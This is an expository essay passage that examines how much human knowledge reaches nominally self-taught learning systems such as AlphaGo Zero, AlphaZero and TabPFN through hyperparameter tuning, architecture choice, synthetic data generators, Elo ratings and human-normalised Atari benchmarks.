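*Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (Wang, Emmerich and colleagues, 2020), the study closest to AlphaZero, varied 12 hyperparameters of an AlphaZero-like program trained on 6 by 6 Othello. Each hyperparameter was tested at a low, a default and a high value while the others stayed at their defaults. Testing every combination would have taken 531,441 training runs of two or three days each. The study found that training was "highly sensitive" to the settings, but each setting in this sweep had only one run, so some of the differences may be noise.

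Wang and colleagues varied the promotion test, among other things. Their default was 40 games and a threshold of 60 per cent, which a player only as strong as its opponent would pass about 8 per cent of the time, or four times as often as in AlphaGo Zero. They also tried four versions of the formula that training minimises, on three games and two board sizes, with eight runs of each. The best version depended on the game, and it usually wasn't the plain sum of the errors in predicting moves and winners. AlphaGo Zero used that sum, so its equal weighting of the two errors was a choice that might have been made differently.

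Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an algorithm gains when people tune it separately for each task. They studied PPO, a widely used algorithm, on five simulated bodies that learn to move, such as a swimmer and a two-legged walker. They tested five values for each of four hyperparameters, which makes 625 combinations, and trained each combination 200 times on every task. With several variants of PPO this came to more than 4.3 million runs. Their measure of sensitivity is

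Φ = (1/|E|) Σₑ max_h Γ(e, h) − max_h (1/|E|) Σₑ Γ(e, h)

where E is the set of tasks, h is a combination of settings and Γ(e, h) is its score on task e, rescaled so that tasks are comparable. The first half of the formula is the average score when each task gets its own best settings. The second half is the average score of the best single combination for all the tasks. In terms of bits, one choice among 625 combinations carries at most 9.3, and five separate choices carry at most 46. Φ therefore shows how much performance up to 37 additional bits of selection can buy.

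Adkins and colleagues tested variants of PPO that rescale some of the numbers the algorithm works with. Several of these variants had been recommended for making tuning easier, but none both improved performance and reduced sensitivity to tuning. Three of them rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the program's usual choice. All three raised the tuned score but also made the algorithm depend more on tuning, and for two of them sensitivity rose by more than performance did. The five tasks in the study were rather similar, so a wider range might well have shown even greater sensitivity.

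*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran every combination of algorithm, task and settings 250 times. For DQN, an algorithm best known for learning Atari games, some step sizes worked well on one task but badly on another.

Tuning can also reverse the result of a comparison between algorithms. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. In 2019 a new algorithm called SimPLe beat Rainbow, then the leading method for Atari games, when each had only 100,000 actions to learn from. Other researchers retuned Rainbow for that limit, without changing the algorithm, and it beat SimPLe. Obando-Ceron and colleagues varied 12 hyperparameters across 108,000 training runs, using two algorithms and 26 games, to find out which ones need retuning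 when the game, the algorithm or the amount of data changes.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals in the largest recent study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 programs with ten algorithms on 114 data sets. The programs learned from recorded behaviour, some of it human, but the tuning problem is much the same as in training without human data. On 49 of the data sets, the algorithm IQL ranked below BCQ with published settings but above it after tuning. A researcher who picks the top-ranked algorithm may therefore be relying on how carefully somebody tuned it.

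### What people still decide

When software chooses the values, people still decide which hyperparameters it may change. Adkins and colleagues count 24 in PPO, excluding those that describe the network, and they tuned four that they considered critical. There are 10,626 ways to pick four out of 24, so choosing which four to tune could carry up to 13.4 bits, more than the 9.3 bits in choosing among 625 combinations of values. The real figure is surely lower, because most engineers would include the learning rates.

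DeepMind's engineers tuned AlphaGo's search and mostly left network training alone because they thought they already had good ways to tune the networks. After each round of tuning, they looked at which settings had mattered most to decide what to tune in the next version.

People also set the range of each hyperparameter. To check whether these ranges were too narrow, Omi and colleagues measured how often a setting lay within 5 per cent of the edge of its range. If good values tended to lie outside the ranges, this should happen more often in the best runs. At the median, the best tenth of runs had settings near the edges only 0.1 percentage points more often than all runs did, so the engineers' ranges probably didn't limit the results much. However, the check can't detect a better region far outside the range, or a useful hyperparameter that nobody included.

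These choices of lists and ranges mostly reflect knowledge of how to train networks, but the objective can reflect what people want from the system. In population-based training, engineers can train the networks on one measure and use another as the objective for selecting among them, including one that gradient descent couldn't use.

For AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, the objective was winning games of Go, which reveals very little about the people who chose it. If the engineers had set the same software to maximise a panel's ratings of each game's beauty, it would still have run a few hundred evaluations and returned ten or so numbers, but those numbers would have depended on what the panel liked, even if no engineer had looked at a single game.

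## Architectures and data generators chosen by results on human-made data

People choose a system's design before they tune it. AlphaGo Zero's engineers took their network design from image recognition, where researchers judge a network by how often it agrees with people about what a photograph shows. Human labels therefore influenced the choice of AlphaGo Zero's design, even though it never trained on photographs or labels.

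### From photographs to Go

The most influential of these labels belong to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes how ImageNet's creators gathered candidate pictures from the photo site Flickr and employed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Many of the search results had little to do with the class, so the workers' judgment determined which pictures stayed.

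Residual networks became well known for their results on ImageNet. A residual network is a stack of blocks, each with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. Each block then only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. AlphaGo Zero used 20 of these blocks in its three-day training run and 40 in its 40-day run.

Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Two used residual blocks, and two used the plainer layers of the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Within each pair, one network predicted both the moves and the winner, while the other divided these jobs between two separate networks. The researchers compared the four versions by playing matches with each one in the program and by testing how well each predicted professionals' moves. Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and doing both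 jobs in one network added roughly another 600. Choosing between residual blocks and plain layers takes only one bit of information, but a player with a 600-point advantage should win about 97 per cent of games.

How much this choice has to do with people depends on why residual networks did well on ImageNet. They may be better at learning from anything laid out on a grid, in which case the labels only measured that ability, and any other large set of pictures would have favoured the same design. Or they may happen to suit the way Mechanical Turk workers sort photographs, in which case the design would reflect something about those workers. The gain in Go is good evidence for the first explanation, because a Go program's strength doesn't depend on anyone's labels.

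Besides the results on photographs, DeepMind's engineers had some evidence from human games that the design would work for Go. Silver and colleagues cite several studies that trained networks to predict experts' moves, including Tristan Cazenave's earlier work on residual networks for Go.

### Lessons from programs that learned from people

AlphaGo Zero also drew on lessons from earlier versions of AlphaGo. The clearest example is the engineers' decision, after tuning those versions, to drop rollouts. Chen and colleagues report that after each round of tuning, the team shared what it had learned with the developers of the next version.

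All the programs in that tuning had learned from human games. The value network in the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol learned from self-play games, but the player in those games had first been trained to imitate people. At the time, the evidence for dropping rollouts could hardly have come from programs that had not learned from human games. According to Silver and colleagues, NeuroGo and RLGO, earlier Go programs that had learned to evaluate positions through self-play, only reached a weak amateur level.

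Keeping or dropping rollouts is a binary choice, so it carries at most one bit of information. That bit is mostly about Go and neural networks, because a good enough value network makes rollouts unnecessary. Dropping rollouts probably removed more human judgment than it added, because the strong Go programs before AlphaGo chose their rollout moves using handwritten features.

The team also drew on how it had trained an earlier value network. For the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, it repeatedly generated fast self-play games and retrained the value network on the results. Silver and colleagues call this an initial step towards the algorithm in AlphaGo Zero. This influence is harder to quantify because the engineers didn't choose the idea from a fixed list of options. They thought of it after watching a program that had learned from people.

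### Rip van Winkle's Razor

When nobody has recorded the options, one can still measure how long a description the finished design needs. Arora and Zhang (2021) developed this idea in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* to find out how far researchers had adapted their networks to the ImageNet test images. ImageNet has 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, but most papers both develop and test their networks on the validation images. Tens of thousands of papers have used the collection, which nobody has refreshed since 2012. Each new design borrows from earlier ones that did well, so information about the validation images could build up. The standard theory for repeated use of a test set allows errors so large that the scores might be meaningless.

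Arora and Zhang's method works like this:

1. Imagine an expert referee who knew everything that anyone knew about mathematics and machine learning when the test set was created, then fell asleep and has only just woken up, like Rip van Winkle in the story.
2. Write the shortest description that would allow this referee to train a network with the same result.
3. Count the bits in the description.

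The referee doesn't need the network's millions of weights, because training starts from random weights. A description that works for at least half of the random starts is enough.

A description of k bits can pick out at most 2ᵏ designs. The referee knows nothing about the test pictures, so which designs these are doesn't depend on the pictures either, and it is unlikely that any of them does much better on the test than it deserves. If p̂ is the measured error and N is the number of test pictures, the highest plausible value of the true error p solves

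p = p̂ + √(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)(k + log2(C/δ)) / N)

Here C is the maximum description length, which Arora and Zhang set at 5,000 bits, and δ is the chance that the bound fails, which they set at 5 per cent. The formula resembles Russo and Zou's bound, with description length in place of mutual information.

The referee would understand an instruction to train with a momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each weight change over into the next, because engineers were using momentum before 2012. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, dates from 2015, so the description has to spell it out. Arora and Zhang turn its formula into a diagram with 12 nodes and 12 arrows. The arrows take 60 bits and the meanings of the nodes take 33, and Arora and Zhang round the total of 93 up to about 100. The order of the layers in a residual network takes another 86 bits.

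The rest of the description is in English. Arora and Zhang count the English as either 1 bit per character, which is roughly how unpredictable English text is, or 10 bits per word. They base the second figure on a vocabulary of 875 words, the size of the dictionary for a simplified English used in aircraft maintenance manuals.

The result also depends on whether the referee knows about AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest by a wide margin. Its creators developed it on the 2010 version of ImageNet and submitted their paper before the 2012 contest began, so the 2012 test set may not have influenced its training methods. Researchers reused many of these methods in later networks, so the descriptions are much shorter if the referee already knows the methods.

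| Network and way of counting English | Length if the referee knows AlexNet | Highest plausible error | Length if not | Highest plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 1 bit per character | 426 bits | 7.39% | 729 bits | 8.49% |
| ResNet-152, 10 bits per word | 556 bits | 7.89% | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264, 1 bit per character | 362 bits | 8.08% | 741 bits | 9.55% |
| DenseNet-264, 10 bits per word | 454 bits | 8.47% | 980 bits | 10.35% |

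ResNet-152 is a residual network with 152 layers, and DenseNet-264 is a later design with more shortcuts. An error means the right label isn't among the network's top five guesses. The measured errors were 4.49 per cent for ResNet-152 and 5.29 per cent for DenseNet-264. So even on the least favourable count, reusing the test pictures made either network look better by at most about 5 percentage points.

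The same figures limit how much information about the labels the design can contain. Each of the 50,000 labels picks one of 1,000 classes, which takes about 10 bits, so together they could hold up to 500,000 bits. A design described in 1,032 bits can contain at most about a five-hundredth of that. AlphaGo Zero used only parts of the design. Its training used a momentum of 0.9 and a factor of 0.0001 on the penalty for large weights. Both numbers also appear in Arora and Zhang's description of ResNet-152, but they are common values that the engineers could have got from many places.

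The count is an upper bound on information about the test set, which is different from human preference. The referee knows everything people knew in 2012, including about vision and each other, so a taste that network designers already shared then adds no bits, even if it affects every network they build. But batch normalisation adds about 100 bits, even if it would have worked just as well on any other pictures.

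Measuring one team's judgment would require a referee who knows the whole field but has never heard of the team or its project. For AlphaGo Zero, residual blocks would then add nothing to the length of the description, because DeepMind found them in published papers. The description would have to cover what the team added, such as the decision to use one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions. Its length would be an upper limit on how much of the engineers' judgment the design contains.

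### New pictures for old tests

Arora and Zhang bounded how bad the problem could be. Recht and colleagues measured its actual extent by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures from Flickr, most of them from the same years as the originals, and again employed Mechanical Turk workers. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from the original source, and two of the researchers, both graduate students, replaced the paid students who had labelled the first set.

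Every network was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. ResNet-152's first guess was right for 78.3 per cent of the original ImageNet pictures but only 67.0 per cent of the new ones. Chance can't explain drops this large, since a test with 10,000 pictures is accurate to within about 1 point.

The newest networks tended to lose the least accuracy on the new pictures. AlexNet fell by 12.5 points, ResNet-152 by 11.3 and the best network in the study by 10.7. If the networks had adapted to the old pictures, the newest should have lost the most, because they came after the longest series of trials. Each additional point on the old ImageNet pictures went with 1.1 additional points on the new ones, and each additional point on the old CIFAR-10 pictures went with 1.7. The order of the networks barely changed, and ResNet-152 came 21st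 on both sets of ImageNet pictures.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, the networks scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet pictures. Small differences in how people select the pictures can therefore move every score by more than 10 points while leaving the ranking almost unchanged. An engineer looking for the best design to copy needs only the ranking, so this part of the labellers' judgment probably had little effect on AlphaGo Zero.

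Arora and Zhang also mention a study by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues of a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. The organisers had kept back fresh test data of the same kind, which avoids the problem of harder pictures. The study found little evidence that competitors had adapted their models much to the test data. Nobody is sure why reusing test data does so little damage. One suggestion is that researchers seldom use information from papers more than a year or two old, but Arora and Zhang doubt that anyone could test this.

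These studies can't rule out every human influence. Recht and colleagues used the same classes, instructions and kinds of labellers as the original teams. If Mechanical Turk workers share a habit, such as accepting a picture only when the object is in the middle, the new test set will reflect it too, and a design that benefits from the habit will do well on both. The replication shows that researchers didn't choose residual networks because of luck with particular pictures, but not that another group of labellers would have led them to the same choice.

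### Artificial tables that resemble real ones

In AlphaGo Zero, the rules of Go determine which games are legal. Where no rules can supply the training data, someone has to write a program that generates it, and can base much of that program on the real world.

TabPFN is a good example. It makes predictions from tables, such as a hospital's list of patients in which the last column records who fell ill again. The user gives it the whole table, with the last column missing for some of the rows, and the network fills in the gaps without any further training. *TabClustPFN* (2026) describes how it learned to do this from about 130 million artificial tables. For each one:

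1. A program draws a random structural causal model, which is a set of variables with arrows between them. The value of each variable depends on the variables that point to it, through a random function and some noise.
2. The program runs this model many times to fill the rows of a table. One column becomes the target that the network has to predict.
3. It splits the rows into a context set, for which the network sees the answers, and a query set, for which it doesn't.
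4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answers in the query set a higher probability.

In the original version, according to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), some of the tables came from randomly drawn neural networks instead. The trained network approximates

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

where D is the rows with known answers, x is a new row, y is its answer and φ is a process that might have produced the table. In words, the network considers every process that the generator could have used, gives more weight to those that fit the known rows, and averages their predictions. How plausible each process is before the network sees any rows depends entirely on the generator. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces a similar group of models, notes that such a network works well on a real table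 to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones.

Developers therefore have a strong reason to check their generators against real tables. In *Mitra*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) present a model trained on several kinds of artificial data, selected partly for "performance on real-world tabular data". They also write that models of this kind generalise well without seeing any real-world data. These statements can both be true because the network never trains on real tables, although the researchers use results on real tables to choose the generators. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) compares the data more directly, applying the same structural measures to artificial tables and two collections of real ones to see whether a generator produces tables similar to those on which people will test the model.

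TabPFN itself has gone through several versions:

| Version | Rows it can handle | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | 1,000 | First version, for clean numerical tables |
| 2 (2025) | 10,000 | Columns of categories, missing values and outliers; richer generator; new architecture |
| 2.5 (2025) | 100,000 | Deeper network |
| 3 (May 2026) | 1 million | New architecture; improved causal generator |
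| 3.5 (September 2026) | 1 million | Wider network; new encoding of table cells; generator aimed at particular kinds of table |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that Prior Labs trained version 3 of the model only on artificial tables but designed it in response to feedback from users. People's wishes therefore affected the model even though it was trained without real data.

In response to results on real data, Prior Labs adjusted the generator for *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) towards tables with many columns, many categories and separate groups. On the BeyondArena benchmark, even the best models trained on generated data had fallen behind carefully tuned conventional ones on several sorts of table, including those with very many rows or columns, with text, or with columns containing many different categories. The models trained on generated data had also done badly when predicting for a group missing from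 the known rows, such as a new hospital, or for a later period.

If that makes six weaknesses, choosing which to work on carries at most 6 bits. Writing the new generator carries far more. The k log2 N limit doesn't apply to it because the engineers changed the source of the training data in response to the results. A better limit would be the length of a description of the changes written for a referee who knows the old generator but has never seen the benchmark.

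TabPFN version 3.5 did better than version 3 on every part of BeyondArena, though tuned conventional networks still came first on grouped, later-period and very large tables. It's hard to tell how much the generator contributed to the improvement, because Prior Labs changed the network at the same time. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) raises the same problem with version 2. BeyondArena is no longer a completely independent test of TabPFN, because its results have helped guide the design.

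Some developers have gone further and trained on real tables. *TabICLv2* (2026) mentions Real-TabPFN, which continues training TabPFN version 2 on real data, and TabDPT, which learned from real tables on a large scale. Real-TabPFN's tables came from the public collections OpenML and Kaggle, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that training on them made its classifications more accurate without any change to the architecture. Those gains suggest that the artificial tables had missed something. Where the real tables contain people's decisions or labels, however, Real-TabPFN falls outside data-free training.

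The effect of tuning a generator depends on what the real tables describe. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* argues that a model's usefulness to lenders depends on how well its training data match the structure of real loan data. If a developer kept revising the generator until the model predicted defaults accurately, the artificial tables might come to reflect how borrowers behave when they run short of money, even though none of the tables would describe a real borrower. This information about people would have entered only through the developer's revisions, which form the outer loop.

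The same reasoning applies to a language model that starts its training on patterns from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a simple rule. The simplest family has 256 rules, so if the developers pick the one that leads to the best later performance on human text, their choice carries at most 8 bits of information about that text. Any human text the model then trains on is direct data, and even a short book contains far more than 8 bits.

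### How blank was the slate?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to this phrase. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats what any system can do as the result of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

These are its built-in algorithms (a), representations (r) and knowledge (k), and its experience (e). In a system that started as a blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be little more than a rule for adjusting weights. But AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied the tree search, the rules of the game, a method for exploiting the symmetry of the board, and convolutional layers, which allow a network to recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board.

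Marcus compares it with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from screen pixels and the score, without rules, tree search or tricks based on symmetry. He suspects that DeepMind also tried the Atari system on Go, failed and didn't report the failure, but he offers no evidence for this. He also complains more generally that researchers try many designs and publish few. This practice is a serious problem for anyone counting selections from the published record.

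He also points out that most of AlphaGo Zero's 17 authors knew Go very well. Ten had worked on the first AlphaGo paper, and one was the European champion Fan Hui.

The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge supplied to the program, including the rules, the grid and the symmetries. It also mentions knowledge that the team left out. Earlier Go programs had a rule against filling in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because doing so is nearly always a mistake. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid the mistake. The list doesn't include tree search or convolution, since a program for another game of the same type could use them unchanged.

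AlphaZero was a test of whether the network's design depended heavily on its makers' knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the network suits chess and shogi less well than Go. Convolution works best when the same local patterns matter everywhere on the board, but in chess a pawn can move two squares only from its starting row, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The team removed the symmetry tricks, which don't work in chess, and otherwise kept the same design. They also tried two ways of representing chess and shogi moves, and the simpler one made training slightly slower but led to almost the same final result. If the design had depended heavily on knowledge of Go, it should have done much worse in the other two games.

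These results didn't persuade Marcus. He accepts that the method may well work for games with two players, no luck and no hidden information, but says the results from the three games can't show more than that. He also sees the removal of the symmetry tricks as one more decision that people made using their own knowledge. He seems to be right about the term "tabula rasa", because the program learned its moves from scratch but used tools that people had chosen because they suited board games.

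However, tree search, convolution and the symmetry of a board contain almost no information about people. Marcus expects harder tasks to need more built-in machinery. He gives the example of Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances, and thinks a program for tasks like this would need a built-in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. If he is right, engineers would have to build a model of people into such a program before training it.

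## Benchmarks, human game records and ratings against people

Many common tests of AI systems involve people. A Go program may play against professionals or try to predict their moves. Researchers compare video-game programs with a human tester, and members of the public vote on chatbots' answers. Each of these scores contains some information about people, but that information can reach a system's weights only if someone uses the score to choose something. A score that a team calculates after training and publishes in a paper does not affect the program it describes, although it may influence the next one.

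### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, inferred from game results. If players a and b have the ratings R_a and R_b, the probability that a wins is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player has a 50 per cent chance of beating an equally rated opponent, a 76 per cent chance with a 200-point lead and a 91 per cent chance with a 400-point lead. Only the difference matters, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change the predictions. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10 as the base. This is probably a slip, because they also say that a 200-point gap means a 75 per cent chance of winning, and with e it would be only 62 per cent.

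Software calculates the ratings by searching for the numbers that make the observed results most likely. Its only input is who played whom and who won. If every player is a version of the same self-taught program, the ratings are not based on any human play.

AlphaGo Zero's final ratings came from a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are the versions that beat Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016. The last column shows the formula's result for each pair of neighbours in the table.

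| Player | Rating | Learned from human games? | Chance of beating the next player down |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | 5,185 | No | 87% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes | 97% |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Yes | 63% |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | No | |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11 in a separate match, which agrees well with the first prediction even though each program had two hours.

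AlphaGo Zero played only against other programs in this evaluation, but the ratings also drew on games against people. Silver and colleagues included the results of AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high, a problem they call self-play bias. It probably arises because a new version of a program gets better at beating its predecessor in particular and improves less against other opponents.

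The results of these matches supplied very little information. A decisive game has two possible results, so its result carries at most one bit, and the five games against Lee Sedol carried at most five. Predictable results carry less. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. If observers had given it a 99 per cent chance of winning each game, each result would have carried 0.08 bits on average, and all sixty together about 5. The moves contain far more information, but ratings are calculated only from results.

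The ratings also played no part in choosing AlphaGo Zero's weights, because its checkpoint test used the win rate between two of its own networks. Even if the engineers had kept the highest-rated checkpoint, the human matches could hardly have changed the order of two checkpoints that had never played a person.

An opponent program can bring human knowledge into a rating. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues rate the chess program against Stockfish, which judges positions by features that human experts designed, such as king safety and pawn structure. DeepMind trained a single network continuously and used the games against Stockfish to report its progress. If it had instead used them to choose which checkpoint to keep, the experts' ideas about chess would have influenced the choice, even though no person played.

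### Predicting human moves

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero's network on records of games between human professionals from the GoKifu collection. For comparison, they tested a network of the same design that they had trained to predict the moves in amateur games from the Go server KGS.

| Network | Correct moves, amateur test games | Correct moves, professional games | Error in predicting the winner, professional games |
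|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 60.4% | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught for 3 days, 20 blocks | – | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught for 40 days, 40 blocks | – | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The 60.4 per cent was a record for this task, but the fair comparison is on the professional games, where the human-trained network led the self-taught network of the same size by 5.3 points. The human-trained network was still the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. The last column gives the average squared error in predicting the winner, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the self-taught networks had lower errors. The preprint's text says the human-trained network was better at predicting who won, which doesn't match its own table.

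As far as the paper shows, the engineers used the professional games only to describe AlphaGo Zero. If they had instead kept whichever of the 700 checkpoints from the three-day run best predicted professionals' moves, that choice would have conveyed at most 9.5 bits of information about human play. They might also have ended up with a weaker player.

The comparison of AlphaGo Zero's network design with three alternatives shows how this could happen. Using a single network to predict both moves and winners added about 600 Elo points but made the predictions of professionals' moves slightly less accurate. An engineer who selected for likeness to human play would therefore have kept two separate networks and ended up with a much weaker program, even though a choice among four designs carries at most 2 bits of information.

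Similarity to human play can be a useful guide to a program's strength. Residual blocks improved both play and the prediction of professional moves, and the 40-day network was stronger than the three-day network and predicted more of those moves. Professionals play well, so a weak program usually becomes more like them as it improves. The measure becomes unreliable once programs are stronger than the people they are compared with.

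### Human concepts in AlphaZero

If a program that never saw human data seems to understand a game in human terms, one might suspect that human knowledge leaked into it through its engineers. A study of AlphaZero's chess network suggests that this would be a hasty conclusion. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the researchers searched the network for ideas that chess players use:

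1. They took a large set of positions and gave each one a value for a human concept, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one with no enemy pawn in its way). Many such concepts already exist as formulas in conventional chess programs.
2. They fed the positions to the network and recorded the numbers that each layer produced.
3. For each layer, they fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict the concept from those numbers.
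4. They did the same for many checkpoints, to find out when during training each concept appeared.

The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the network's inner layers than from the raw board, which suggests that the network had computed something closely related to them. Early in training, its estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material, meaning which pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important only later, much as they do for a person learning chess. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run.

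AlphaZero's play also came to resemble people's. Silver and colleagues found that during training AlphaZero discovered and often played all 12 of the most popular human openings, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database. But McGrath and colleagues found notable differences between how its openings changed during training and how human openings changed over the history of chess.

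These ideas probably emerged because they help a player win, as with the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered. McGrath and colleagues applied their probes after training, so the probes can't have put the concepts in the network. The second run used the same design as the first, so it doesn't completely rule out an influence from the engineers, but that design contains no reference to king safety.

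A probe also shows only a correlation, so it can't establish that the network uses a concept when it picks a move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the probes' reconstructions tended to be incomplete. In any case, king safety is a concept about chess rather than people. Better evidence of leakage would be a resemblance that the game doesn't explain, such as a habit that human players share even though it loses them games.

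### Human-normalised Atari scores

Many researchers test learning programs on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The games' points can't simply be averaged, because a game of Pong ends with a score between −21 and 21 while other games award thousands. The usual solution is the human-normalised score, which *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) defines as

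normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The three quantities are the raw scores of the program, random play and a human tester. A result of 0 means the program scored the same as random play, and 1, or 100 per cent, means it equalled the tester.

The formula uses one human score per game. That score can't change which program comes first in a single game, because the formula subtracts one constant from every program's score and divides by another. It does affect results combined across several games, because it determines how much each raw point counts. A game in which the tester barely beat random play gets a very large weight.

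Suppose two programs play three games, with normalised scores in brackets:

| Game | Random | Human | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 120 (1.2) | 90 (0.9) |
| 2 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,300 (1.1) | 1,000 (0.8) |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 (0.5) | 210 (10.0) |
| Mean | | | 0.93 | 3.90 |
| Median | | | 1.1 | 0.9 |

B has the higher mean, but A has the higher median. B's high mean comes entirely from game 3, where the tester scored only 20 points more than random play. If the tester had scored 410 in that game, A and B would have had normalised scores of 0.025 and 0.5 there, and means of 0.78 and 0.73. A would then have led on both measures, although neither program had played any differently. An engineer's choice of the program with the higher mean therefore depends on one person's skill at one game, though it still carries at most one bit of information.

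Similarly, in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari games as a test, one of the five learning methods looked far better than the others on the average normalised score, entirely because of its results in Zaxxon. The median was less sensitive to that game, but it can be manipulated too. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that researchers can get a high median and a poor mean by adjusting the settings for games near the median. Human scores then affect the tuning, because they help determine which games are near the median.

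How impressive the results look depends on the tester's skill. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes the standard human scores as a beginner's and applies the formula to the world records, which were available for 58 of its 61 games. The median record is about 4,400 per cent. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of about 200 per cent, well above the tester but far below the best players.

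Researchers can replace human scores with a program's. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* uses those of Double DQN, an older algorithm, in some of its comparisons. The games' designers still decided what earns points, but those decisions are part of the environment and don't change with an engineer's opinion of the results.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses scores in both ways. It studies world models, networks that predict what a game will show next so that a program can practise inside the predictions. Lu and colleagues used the human scores only to put 26 games on a common scale in a chart. For each of five world models, they tried three values of a setting and kept the one with the best raw result in Pong. Those five choices carry at most 7.9 bits of information, none of which depends on how well a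 person plays.

### Developing methods on one game

People also decide which game to test on. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get through a long series of hazards before earning many points, so a program that tries actions at random hardly ever finds out what it should be doing. The game became a popular test for exploration methods, which encourage a program to try unfamiliar things. Most of them add a bonus to the reward:

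r = r_game + β · r_bonus

The bonus is larger when the program reaches a situation it has rarely seen, and β sets the bonus's weight. One method, pseudo-counts, estimates how often the program has seen similar screens and gives a bonus of one over the square root of that number. Another trains a network to predict the output of a second, random network and gives a bonus when the prediction is poor, which tends to happen on unfamiliar screens.

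Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether these methods also succeeded in other games. Earlier studies had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so the researchers gave every method the same version of Rainbow and 200 million frames of play. For comparison, they included ε-greedy, a very simple method in which the program usually takes the action it estimates to be best and occasionally takes a random one. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was common practice, and then ran every method on 60 games.

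On Montezuma's Revenge, three of the four bonus methods averaged close to 5,000 points and ε-greedy did poorly. On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses and ε-greedy showed no visible difference, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy was clearly ahead. Over the whole suite, the bonuses helped in a few games and hurt by about as much in others. Methods that did better on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on the rest. Only Noisy Networks, which adds randomness to the network's weights and uses no bonus, had better results across the suite, and it had done badly on Montezuma's Revenge. An earlier, shorter version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), reported much the same pattern on a smaller set of games.

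The bias towards Montezuma's Revenge might have come from the tuning, so the researchers retuned two of the bonus methods on five other games. This helped on those games. In Seaquest, for example, one method's advantage over ε-greedy rose from 120 to 140 per cent. Retuning didn't help on easy games outside that set, and the overall conclusion stayed the same. The bias therefore seems to lie in the methods themselves, which researchers had developed while paying close attention to Montezuma's Revenge.

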